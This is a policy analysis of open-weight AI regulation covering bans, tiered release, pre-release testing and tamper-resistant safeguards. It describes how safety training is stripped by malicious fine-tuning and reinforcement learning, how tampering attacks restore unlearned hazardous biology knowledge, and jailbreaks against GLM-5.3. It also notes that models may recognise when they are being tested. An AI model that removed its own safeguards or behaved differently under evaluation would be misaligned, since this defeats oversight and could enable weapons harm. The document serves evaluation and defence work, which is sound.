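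Governments could also put pressure on the companies that store or run models. According to Lawfare, the options under discussion in Washington in the summer of 2026 included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would matter commercially, since Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi K3 for a share of the revenue, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Center for AI Safety. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. A hosting company can refuse a customer, but it cannot stop people from running the model on private hardware.

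Bans by country of origin are the least suited to preventing catastrophe. They entered the discussion in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the administration considered sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of distilling American models. Such measures might punish copying or reduce dependence on a rival, but they would bar harmless Chinese models without restricting dangerous American ones.

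### The free-speech objection

An American ban would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before publishing. If weights are speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them is of this kind. Researchers exchange and study weights as information, which supports treating them as speech. But nobody reads a file of billions of numbers for its message, and most people download it to run the model.

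Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. These would probably include precise criteria, a deadline for the agency's decision and a quick appeal to a court. Under such a system, a ban on models that give substantial help in making a pandemic virus would be more likely to be upheld than one as broad as Huang's clause on vulnerabilities. The agency would also need evidence about the particular model to justify each refusal, so even a ban would depend on testing before release.

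## The case for conditions that still allow release

A developer can still publish a model's weights after a delay but cannot undo their publication. This also supports a milder policy than a ban, under which developers wait briefly before publishing a very capable model and use the time to find out whether it is dangerous. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open while more information arrives. Staying closed need not be permanent. According to Webster, Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

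Testing a model before release could be worth more than either publishing it at once or banning it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose again that publishing a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but carry a one in 2,000 chance of enabling an attack that costs $10 trillion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so publishing at once is worth $5 billion on average, while a ban is worth nothing. Now suppose that a test delays publication at a cost of $200 million and has an even chance of catching the danger if it exists. The test halves the expected damage to $2.5 billion, so testing first is worth about $7.3 billion.

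If the danger is more likely, with a chance of one in 500, publishing at once loses $10 billion on average. The same test only cuts that loss to about $200 million, which is slightly worse than a ban. A test that caught the danger nine times in ten would turn the loss into an average gain of about $7.8 billion. As models become more dangerous, conditional release needs better tests to remain better than a ban.

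Waiting has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. A government can test the model, and it can also watch what happens with similar closed models, though watching helps only a country that is behind. Chinese experts have told Webster that any extraordinary dangers will probably appear first in American models, which lead the open Chinese ones by roughly six months. Chinese officials could then block a planned release or allow it with targeted safeguards.

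Developers also have too little reason to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer's payoff as its profit minus only a share of the harm its model causes. Such a developer keeps all the profit from an early release while others bear most of the damage, which is an argument for making the wait compulsory.

Commey mainly argues, however, that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. Well-funded attackers may steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign release, while poorly funded defenders often cannot. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it has one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). The baseline rates, which are assumed, not measured, are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, attackers have a 61% chance of holding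 an equivalent model after a year of restriction, and defenders have a 50% chance. After two weeks, the chances are 3.6% and 2.7%. A long restriction could therefore give attackers a real advantage over defenders, but a short delay for testing would make little difference.

Less skilled attackers, however, have few substitutes, so they gain almost the full capability from a release. Commey compares hosted access, early access for defenders, and open weights with or without safeguards, and finds that each is the best policy under some assumptions.

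### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose making models more open as developers demonstrate that the models are safe. Developers would still release most models as they do now. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would either let only vetted researchers download the weights or let people experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use the model without getting the weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

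Vetted downloads are modeled on medical research, where the UK Biobank and the American database dbGaP give sensitive health and genetic data only to researchers who pass checks and meet security standards. But a single leak of a model's weights has the same effect as publication, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A sandbox is safer because the weights never leave the developer's control, though it gives researchers less freedom.

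In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel use OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to explain why they would not leave these decisions to companies. OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025 for more safety testing. It fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI had followed its own rules with no outside oversight, and its competitors were free to ignore those rules.

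In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues also make a concession that governments promoting open-weight AI will dislike. They accept that some future models may be too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them, and conclude that a model nobody can release safely should not be released at all.

### The Concordia AI and Zhipu framework

In November 2026 Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3 and a company that depends on open release, endorsed a similar approach in voluntary guidelines it wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab produced in July. Many of the general framework's protections, such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests, stop working once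 the weights are public, so the guidelines replace them. The guidelines cover only open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match the frontier.

Tse and colleagues judge the danger of a release along four dimensions:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people use a model, including any oversight. A closed developer can impose the same limits on every customer, but a published model can end up anywhere.
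- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including accidents. The people involved range from ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks to organisations with resources like a developer's. Publication reaches all of them at once.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do that a harmful plan would need. Testers can assess a closed model as its developer runs it, but with an open one they have to estimate the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning.
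- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. It improves, for example, when companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb.

This is why Tse and colleagues set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. Suppose a closed provider's controls stop nine out of ten dangerous requests. If the same model were published and people made the same requests, ten times as many would succeed. More people would also be able to modify the model. To keep the expected harm the same, the open model has to be less capable.

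Brookings warns that rules which penalise open models would give closed ones an advantage, and a lower threshold for open models does this by design. The difference in thresholds is fair only if closed developers use the controls they have. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes effective internal governance. A closed provider that sells fine-tuning without supervising it should therefore lose some of the benefit of its higher threshold.

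The framework has two weaknesses as a basis for law. Its threshold is an overall judgement without numerical criteria, so a developer that wants to publish can judge its own model generously. Tse and colleagues also allow a model to be acceptable in a resilient society but not in a fragile one, but a developer cannot restrict published weights to resilient societies, so countries with poor defences would receive the model on the same day as everyone else.

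The framework also recommends lighter duties for models well below the best closed models. This spares small developers, but as the best closed models improve, a model could fall far behind them and still be able to help someone make a weapon. A government would therefore also need a fixed limit on dangerous abilities.

### Where obligations and motives conflict

A government that promotes open weights will more readily accept an obligation that doesn't undermine its reasons for promoting them. Suppose capability tests take two weeks, a model must pass a tamper-resistance test before publication, the ceiling is below the frontier, and staged release holds the weights back for three months. These obligations would then conflict with the government's reasons roughly as follows.

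| Motive for promotion | Two-week capability test | Required tamper resistance | Ceiling below the frontier | Three-month staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over data and systems | Almost none | Serious if it blocks adaptation or defensive work | Moderate, since weaker models remain available | Slight |
| Academic research | Almost none | Moderate, since researchers need to alter models | Moderate, since the strongest weights stay private | Slight |
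| Becoming the global standard | Slight | Moderate, if models are harder to adapt | Serious if rivals publish stronger models | Serious if rivals publish sooner |
| Making up for scarce computing power | Slight | Moderate, if outsiders find models harder to improve | Moderate, since outsiders improve only weaker models | Moderate, since improvements come later |
| Helping domestic chipmakers | Almost none | Almost none | Slight if developers share weights privately | Slight if developers share weights privately |
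| Influence in developing countries | Almost none | Slight | Slight if rivals keep to the same ceiling | Slight |
| Having the strongest model open | Almost none | Serious if strong models cannot pass | Complete | Moderate, since a rival may overtake it |

The two-week test hardly affects any of these motives. Companies already wait about this long before an open release for their own reasons, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Zhipu issued its release statement for GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) gave 28 August as the date for the open release. If testers got the model before its launch, the test might not delay publication at all. The American plan's promise to leave the choice to developers is still an obstacle, because the disagreement there is about who decides, however short the delay.

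A tamper-resistance test is also a light burden if the developer only has to measure and report the result. A pass mark would be harder to meet, because Tse and colleagues find that current safeguards usually fail under the full range of changes that people can make to published weights. If no strong model could pass, the requirement would amount to a ban on strong open-weight models. If developers did pass, they might do so by making models harder to alter for any purpose, including use in hospitals or research.

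A ceiling below the frontier defeats the aim of having the strongest model open, but it does much less damage to other aims. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) explains that countries worried about their sovereignty see open Chinese models as an attractive alternative to a contract with an American provider. A second-best model still gives them that alternative. The American plan, as reproduced by AGORA, calls for "leading open models", which could mean the best of the open models or open models that are better than all others, including closed ones. A ceiling is compatible only with the first meaning.

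A country that accepts a ceiling loses little influence if its rivals keep to it too, so much depends on whether the United States and China would adopt one together. Hedlin thinks shared standards would be easier to agree on if both countries were developing frontier open-weight models, because their commitments would then be comparable. If the United States proposed limits when none of its own open models were strong enough to be affected, China might see the proposal as a pretext for holding back Chinese companies. On this view, American efforts to build better open models would also help the two countries agree to limit them.

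Staged release causes the most trouble in the competition to set a standard, because a three-month delay may be long enough to lose programmers to a competitor. Banks and laboratories can wait, but only if the developer commits to a publication date, because otherwise they are buying a closed model with no assurance that its weights will be released.

### A condition could become a ban by delay

Supporters of open release fear that officials would use a condition to stop publication without having to defend a ban. An agency could take six months over a two-week test, ask for more tests or change its criteria, while the model lost its market. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's new AI framework as a de facto licensing system. As of October, the administration had still not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered.

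A deadline would answer much of this objection. The developer could publish when the time ran out unless the agency had made a specific written finding about that model. A dangerous model might then be released because the agency had too few testers, so the agency would need enough experts and early access to the weights. A delay for testing can end in publication, as it did when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. But OpenAI chose that delay itself and could end it at any time.

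A deadline would not help a developer that had to prove its model safe. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Under a weaker rule, the developer could publish unless testers found a serious danger. The two rules have the same result for a model with modest abilities. But if a model is very capable and people can remove its safeguards, the developer may be unable to prove it safe even when no test has found a danger. In that case, the stricter rule would act as a ban. Governments that promote open-weight AI could accept the weaker rule much more easily, but it relies heavily on the quality of the tests.

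### A pass could lend approval to an unsafe release

People who favour a ban have the opposite worry, that officials and users may treat a passed test as proof of safety and that the developer can point to it after something goes wrong. GLM-5.3 shows how a developer can follow a careful process and still publish a capable model with weak safeguards. Tse and colleagues, three of whom list Zhipu as their organisation, cite its release as good practice because vetted security partners tested the model first and the weights came last. Yet Anthropic's researchers got past its safeguards with simple techniques in most of their attempts.

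Comparisons with existing models can also make each new release look acceptable. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss on practical biology knowledge, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, so by that measure gpt-oss added little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such small increases can accumulate, which is why Tse and colleagues want developers to review the overall trend periodically. Comparing every new model with those available on a fixed date would be a firmer remedy, because each release would not lower the standard for the next.

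Testers can reduce false reassurance by reporting which attacks they tried and how much effort they spent, instead of certifying a model as safe. Independent testers would be more credible than the developer's own staff. Even so, a test could do more harm than good if it led a government to approve a model it would otherwise have banned. The US and Chinese governments both encourage open release, so for now models would probably be released even without testing.

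## Whether tests before release can show what a modified model could do

A rule that lets developers publish unless testers find a serious danger works only if testers can find such dangers. Most evaluations of dangerous capabilities examine a model as its developer built it, which suits a closed model but not one that anyone can retrain.

### Why ordinary tests understate the danger

In an ordinary evaluation, testers write prompts and record the answers. They may try many jailbreaks, but they cannot try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are far more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) than particles in the known universe. The worst answer testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can give. For an open-weight model, the true worst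 case may be much further from that bound, because an attacker can change the weights as well as the prompt.

Che and colleagues took a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and applied eight methods meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. Including copies saved at different stages and one model from other researchers, they had 65 models to attack. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model itself by altering its weights or internal calculations.

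The original model answered 70% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. After it was treated with one of the most successful forgetting methods, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The number fell to 60 when UK AISI contributed its own unpublished prompt attacks. All 65 were made from one small model, so the results may not hold for larger ones. But Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with size. They also note that the strongest models increasingly recognise when they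 are being tested, which is another reason to distrust a low score.

Strictly, tampering tests only raise the lower bound on what attackers could get from a model, since someone with more money or better data might get more out of the same weights. Tse and colleagues say instead that these tests give an upper bound.

### How a worst-case test works

An evaluation for an open release follows much the same order as one for a closed model, but the work at each step differs.

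| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threat | People who use the service as the developer runs it | People who can also retrain the model, with an assumed budget and level of skill |
| Remove the safeguards | Try to get past them with jailbreaks | Train the model to stop refusing |
| Fine-tune for the worst case | Necessary if customers can fine-tune the model or thieves might steal it | Train the model in the dangerous field, with the tools an attacker would have |
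| Compare | Mainly with the developer's own danger thresholds | Also with the open and closed models that attackers can already use |
| Decide | Release, with the option of tightening safeguards later | Publish, delay or withhold, knowing that publication is final |

OpenAI published the first study of this kind, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the paper, other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful prompts. The team assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They tested the model's capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. They did not test a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they thought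 gpt-oss was far from the danger level and fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's safeguards with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would not have shown what a modified one could do. After malicious fine-tuning, the model scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

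The team then tried to make the model more capable in each field. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it answered specialist questions and checked laboratory protocols for errors that another model had inserted. It improved substantially on many tests but still fell short of experts at finding faults in protocols.

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The training hardly improved its performance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals unlocked no hidden ability. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. The team estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An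 attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but they would attract attention on a live network.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, beyond the help they could get elsewhere. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests, did worse on the rest, and did no better at hacking. In outside tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher in biology than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. The team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison with them probably overstated the relative risk of gpt-oss.

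OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it might add a little to the biological risk. The strongest reason to trust that conclusion is that OpenAI used its own best training methods in the tests, which few attackers could match. But the datasets were small and the tools were basic. OpenAI also didn't try restoring the hazardous biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data, which might have made the model more capable.

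### Later tests of open-weight models

Thinking Machines, the American company behind the Inkling models, described a similar process in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Of these, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and found them no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

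The company published no scores, so outsiders can't judge how close Inkling came to adding risk. The fine-tuning it describes also only removed refusals, whereas OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to get better at the dangerous tasks themselves. Removing refusals shows what a model already knows, but gives little evidence of what more training could add.

Government testers have done less to modify the models they examine. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights after Zhipu published them in June and ran the model on its own servers. One test, ExploitBench, covers 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and earns credit for each stage it reaches towards taking control of the program. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and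 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

CAISI compares models across many tests by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. A model's chance of solving a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 had similar cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

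GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that required it to build an exploit. Its safeguards apparently depended more on how a request was worded than on the work involved. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it called its safeguard results a lower bound. Removing refusals would have made little difference on the exploit tasks, which the model never refused, but it might have mattered much more in biology. There, CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

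CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service and four days before it released the weights. The results therefore came out early enough to inform a decision about open release, although nothing required Moonshot to consider them.

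Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious stage, running any code the attacker chooses, whereas the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also tried it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

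UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 quickly, but they could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They based their overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, and they reported no attempt to fine-tune the model. The assessment is good evidence of what Kimi K3 could do when it launched, but weaker evidence of what a determined group could get it to do by modifying it.

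### The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the hardest case for relying on such tests. Zhipu announced it two months after publishing GLM-5.2. The company kept the same base model and changed only the later training, yet the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Differences between test runs could account for a few points, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show, but not for thirty. If more training can raise a score this much, a reassuring test of one set of weights may be weak evidence of what a modified version could do.

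GLM-5.2 already attempted every exploit task, so removing its refusals would not have revealed the danger, though giving it more time might have revealed some of it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that many evaluations allow a model only one restrictive computing budget, so a low score may reflect the limit more than the model's ability. CAISI, for example, allowed 300 messages per ExploitBench task.

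On another cybersecurity benchmark, a message limit hid much of what open-weight models could do. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares 19 open-weight models with seven closed ones. Under the usual rules, a model that runs out of messages gets zero for the whole task, even if it has completed parts of it. When models had enough turns to finish, the two best open-weight ones matched or beat the two strongest closed ones. Longer tests are an easy improvement, but they can't reproduce the effect of months of further training.

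Malicious fine-tuning is the test closest to what Zhipu did. The gpt-oss study is not encouraging, because extra training in hacking barely raised the scores. If Zhipu had run the same test on GLM-5.2 and got the same result, it might have concluded that the model was near its limit. Wallace and colleagues blamed most of gpt-oss's failures on general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks. Training that corrects those weaknesses could make a model a much better hacker, even if nobody intended it.

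How much this matters depends on who could have repeated Zhipu's work. A criminal gang with a million dollars probably could not have turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, and a fine-tuning test on OpenAI's scale roughly approximates what such a gang could do. A state laboratory might have managed it, though a laboratory that capable may have strong models of its own. The larger worry is that one capable group could do the work and publish the result for others to use.

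Zhipu probably had the best evidence of what GLM-5.2 could do with further training. It released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, so it was probably already working on the newer model when it published the older one. Governments could require developers seeking to release a model to report the scores of any further-trained versions they have. Testers could also fine-tune a model with several budgets and publish all the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they have not found the limit of what fine-tuning can add.

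The jump is a much weaker objection to testing GLM-5.3 itself. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, later training, design, tools or release method. Under that rule, Zhipu could not have relied on GLM-5.2's results, and ordinary tests of the new model would have revealed most of its new ability before anyone could download it. Re-testing catches the developer's own improvements but doesn't protect against outsiders who improve an earlier model and ignore the rule.

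### How much testing to require

Most models can't do anything especially dangerous, so putting all of them through OpenAI's procedure would be wasteful. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that most testing practices suit closed models and overlook the particular risks of open ones. It proposes four criteria for proportional evaluation. Too little testing is far more common than too much. Of the 37 open-weight model families the paper reviewed, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none.

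A regulator still needs grounds for deciding which tests to demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, finds that no clear scientific method exists for this. Under its criteria, a suitable test should be realistic, follow sound measurement practice and be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance.

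A prompt-only test of an open-weight model is unrealistic because attackers can do more than write prompts. The simulated-network tests in the gpt-oss study were not sensitive enough. Every model scored zero on them unless it got hints, so they could not have shown whether fine-tuning had made gpt-oss slightly more dangerous.

Tse and colleagues recommend lighter duties for weaker models, standard tests for a release that matches the best closed models, and the most intensive testing and an outside audit for one that surpasses them. A regulator could start with cheap tests on a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests, and require full malicious fine-tuning only if that copy came near a danger threshold. The GLM-5.3 jump is a reason to set a wide margin for what counts as near.

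Full testing is expensive. Wallace and colleagues do not give the cost of their study, but they assumed an attacker with a computing budget between $1 million and $10 million. Spending that much on one test would have taken about 1% to 10% of Zhipu's 2025 revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million, and each major release would need a new test. A company worth tens of billions of dollars can afford this, but a startup might not be able to.

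Extending the requirement to every modified version would be impossible for now. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that open-weight models are already so numerous and varied that evaluating them all is hard, and that tampering tests are especially hard to run at that scale because fine-tuning takes so much computing power. Even a narrower rule, aimed at the original developers of the most capable models, would need to cover anyone who spends heavily on making one of those models more capable.

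### Who should run the tests

Developers are best equipped to do the fine-tuning because they know how they trained the model and have the machines and data to train it further. But a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to stop testing once the results are reassuring.

Outside testers have less reason to stop early, but they need the weights, or at least fine-tuning access, to remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. They also need good security, because a successful worst-case test produces a more dangerous model than the one they received. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and described its methods only in outline. These precautions were sensible, but they make the study harder to check.

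Governments have shown that they can test models quickly, but they have not always published the results quickly. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The joint Kimi K3 assessment took days. The United States, Britain and eight other governments already share testing methods, which would make more joint work easier.

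Testing each other's models is harder for the United States and China. Before an open release, CAISI could fine-tune a Chinese model only if the developer handed over its weights, and either government might object to that. Each government could more easily supervise tests of its own country's models, using methods both had agreed on. Open release makes this arrangement easier to enforce because the other government can then download the weights and repeat the tests. A developer that reported falsely low scores would therefore risk exposure.

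### How well scores predict harm

Even if a score is accurate, strong performance on a test may not translate into real harm. Test results probably translate most directly in cybersecurity, because real attacks also take place on computers. ExploitBench uses flaws from real software, and attackers do exploit known flaws before people install the patches. But the simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

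Test scores are a much less certain guide in biology, because someone has to do the lab work by hand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on one test of practical knowledge. But a novice who gets expert advice may still make mistakes in the lab, such as contaminating the cells.

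The largest public trial on this question suggests that good test scores overstate the help novices get. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

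With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were also signs that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

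These results are relevant to gpt-oss because the models available in the trial included o3, the main closed model OpenAI compared it with. The companies had also switched off the separate filters that block dangerous requests. If fine-tuned gpt-oss was about as capable in biology as o3, it would probably have given novices only modest help too. The trial is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions.

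The trial's results are also less informative about current open-weight models. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about equal overall to GPT-5.2, a model released four months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, especially once people combine models with better tools. An eight-week trial is too slow to repeat before every release. But a government could run a larger trial for each generation of models, using harmless tasks and a fine-tuned open-weight model, and use the results to decide what score on a quicker test should cause concern.

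## Whether safeguards can survive malicious fine-tuning

Nearly all current safeguards fail quickly under malicious fine-tuning because of how developers train models to refuse. If safeguards could survive it, a government promoting open-weight AI could let developers publish quite capable models and rely on the safeguards.

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase, in which it processes large amounts of text. Later, in refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals to teach it to decline such requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place, so a little more training can undo the change.

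In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) before and after removing their safeguards. Fine-tuning on 51 examples was enough to remove them. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the stripped versions complied with up to 95%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of related biology barely changed, which means the safeguards had hidden the models' knowledge without reducing it.

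Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's usable dangerous capability by multiplying its score on that test by its compliance rate. The smallest model scored about 55% on the test and the largest about 85%. If both complied with 95% of requests once their safeguards were removed, their estimates would be 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards in place, most of the models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size. The difference between a model's estimates with and without safeguards, which they call the safety gap, therefore widens as models grow. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

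The measure is rough because the test questions are harmless, and a model might do worse on dangerous ones. Fine-tuning also made most of the models 10 to 30 percentage points worse at trivia, though larger models lost less. Even so, the results support testing models with their safeguards removed.

Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. For example, a hospital that adapts a model to its records might remove some of the model's refusals without noticing.

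### What an attacker budget would specify

No safeguard can withstand unlimited training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning onerous enough. An obligation would therefore have to state how onerous the fine-tuning must be.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) suggests rating AI safeguards the way burglary-resistant safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for an AI model would state how much dangerous data the attacker has, how many fine-tuning steps they can run (each step adjusts the weights once, using a batch of examples) and how much they can spend on computing.

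The rating would also need to cover the model's general ability. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could make a model completely tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with noise, but the model would be useless. An attack that makes a model answer every request but ruins its competence also achieves little.

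A standard should base its fine-tuning budget on the best-resourced group that might remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for others to use. That group could have far more money and skill than a typical criminal.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues developed one of the best-known defences, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. The training program then simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model towards dangerous knowledge, measures how far the attack succeeded, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. It repeats this many times with different attacks. In simplified notation, the program looks for weights θ that minimise

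a × D(attack(θ)) + b × L(θ)

where D is the danger that remains after an attack, averaged over the simulated attacks, and L is the loss of general ability. The constants a and b set the balance between them.

Much depends on how the developer measures D. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's errors, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by training the model to remain uncertain about the next word in dangerous text, which eventually blocked the simulated attack throughout. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. According to Qi and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps.

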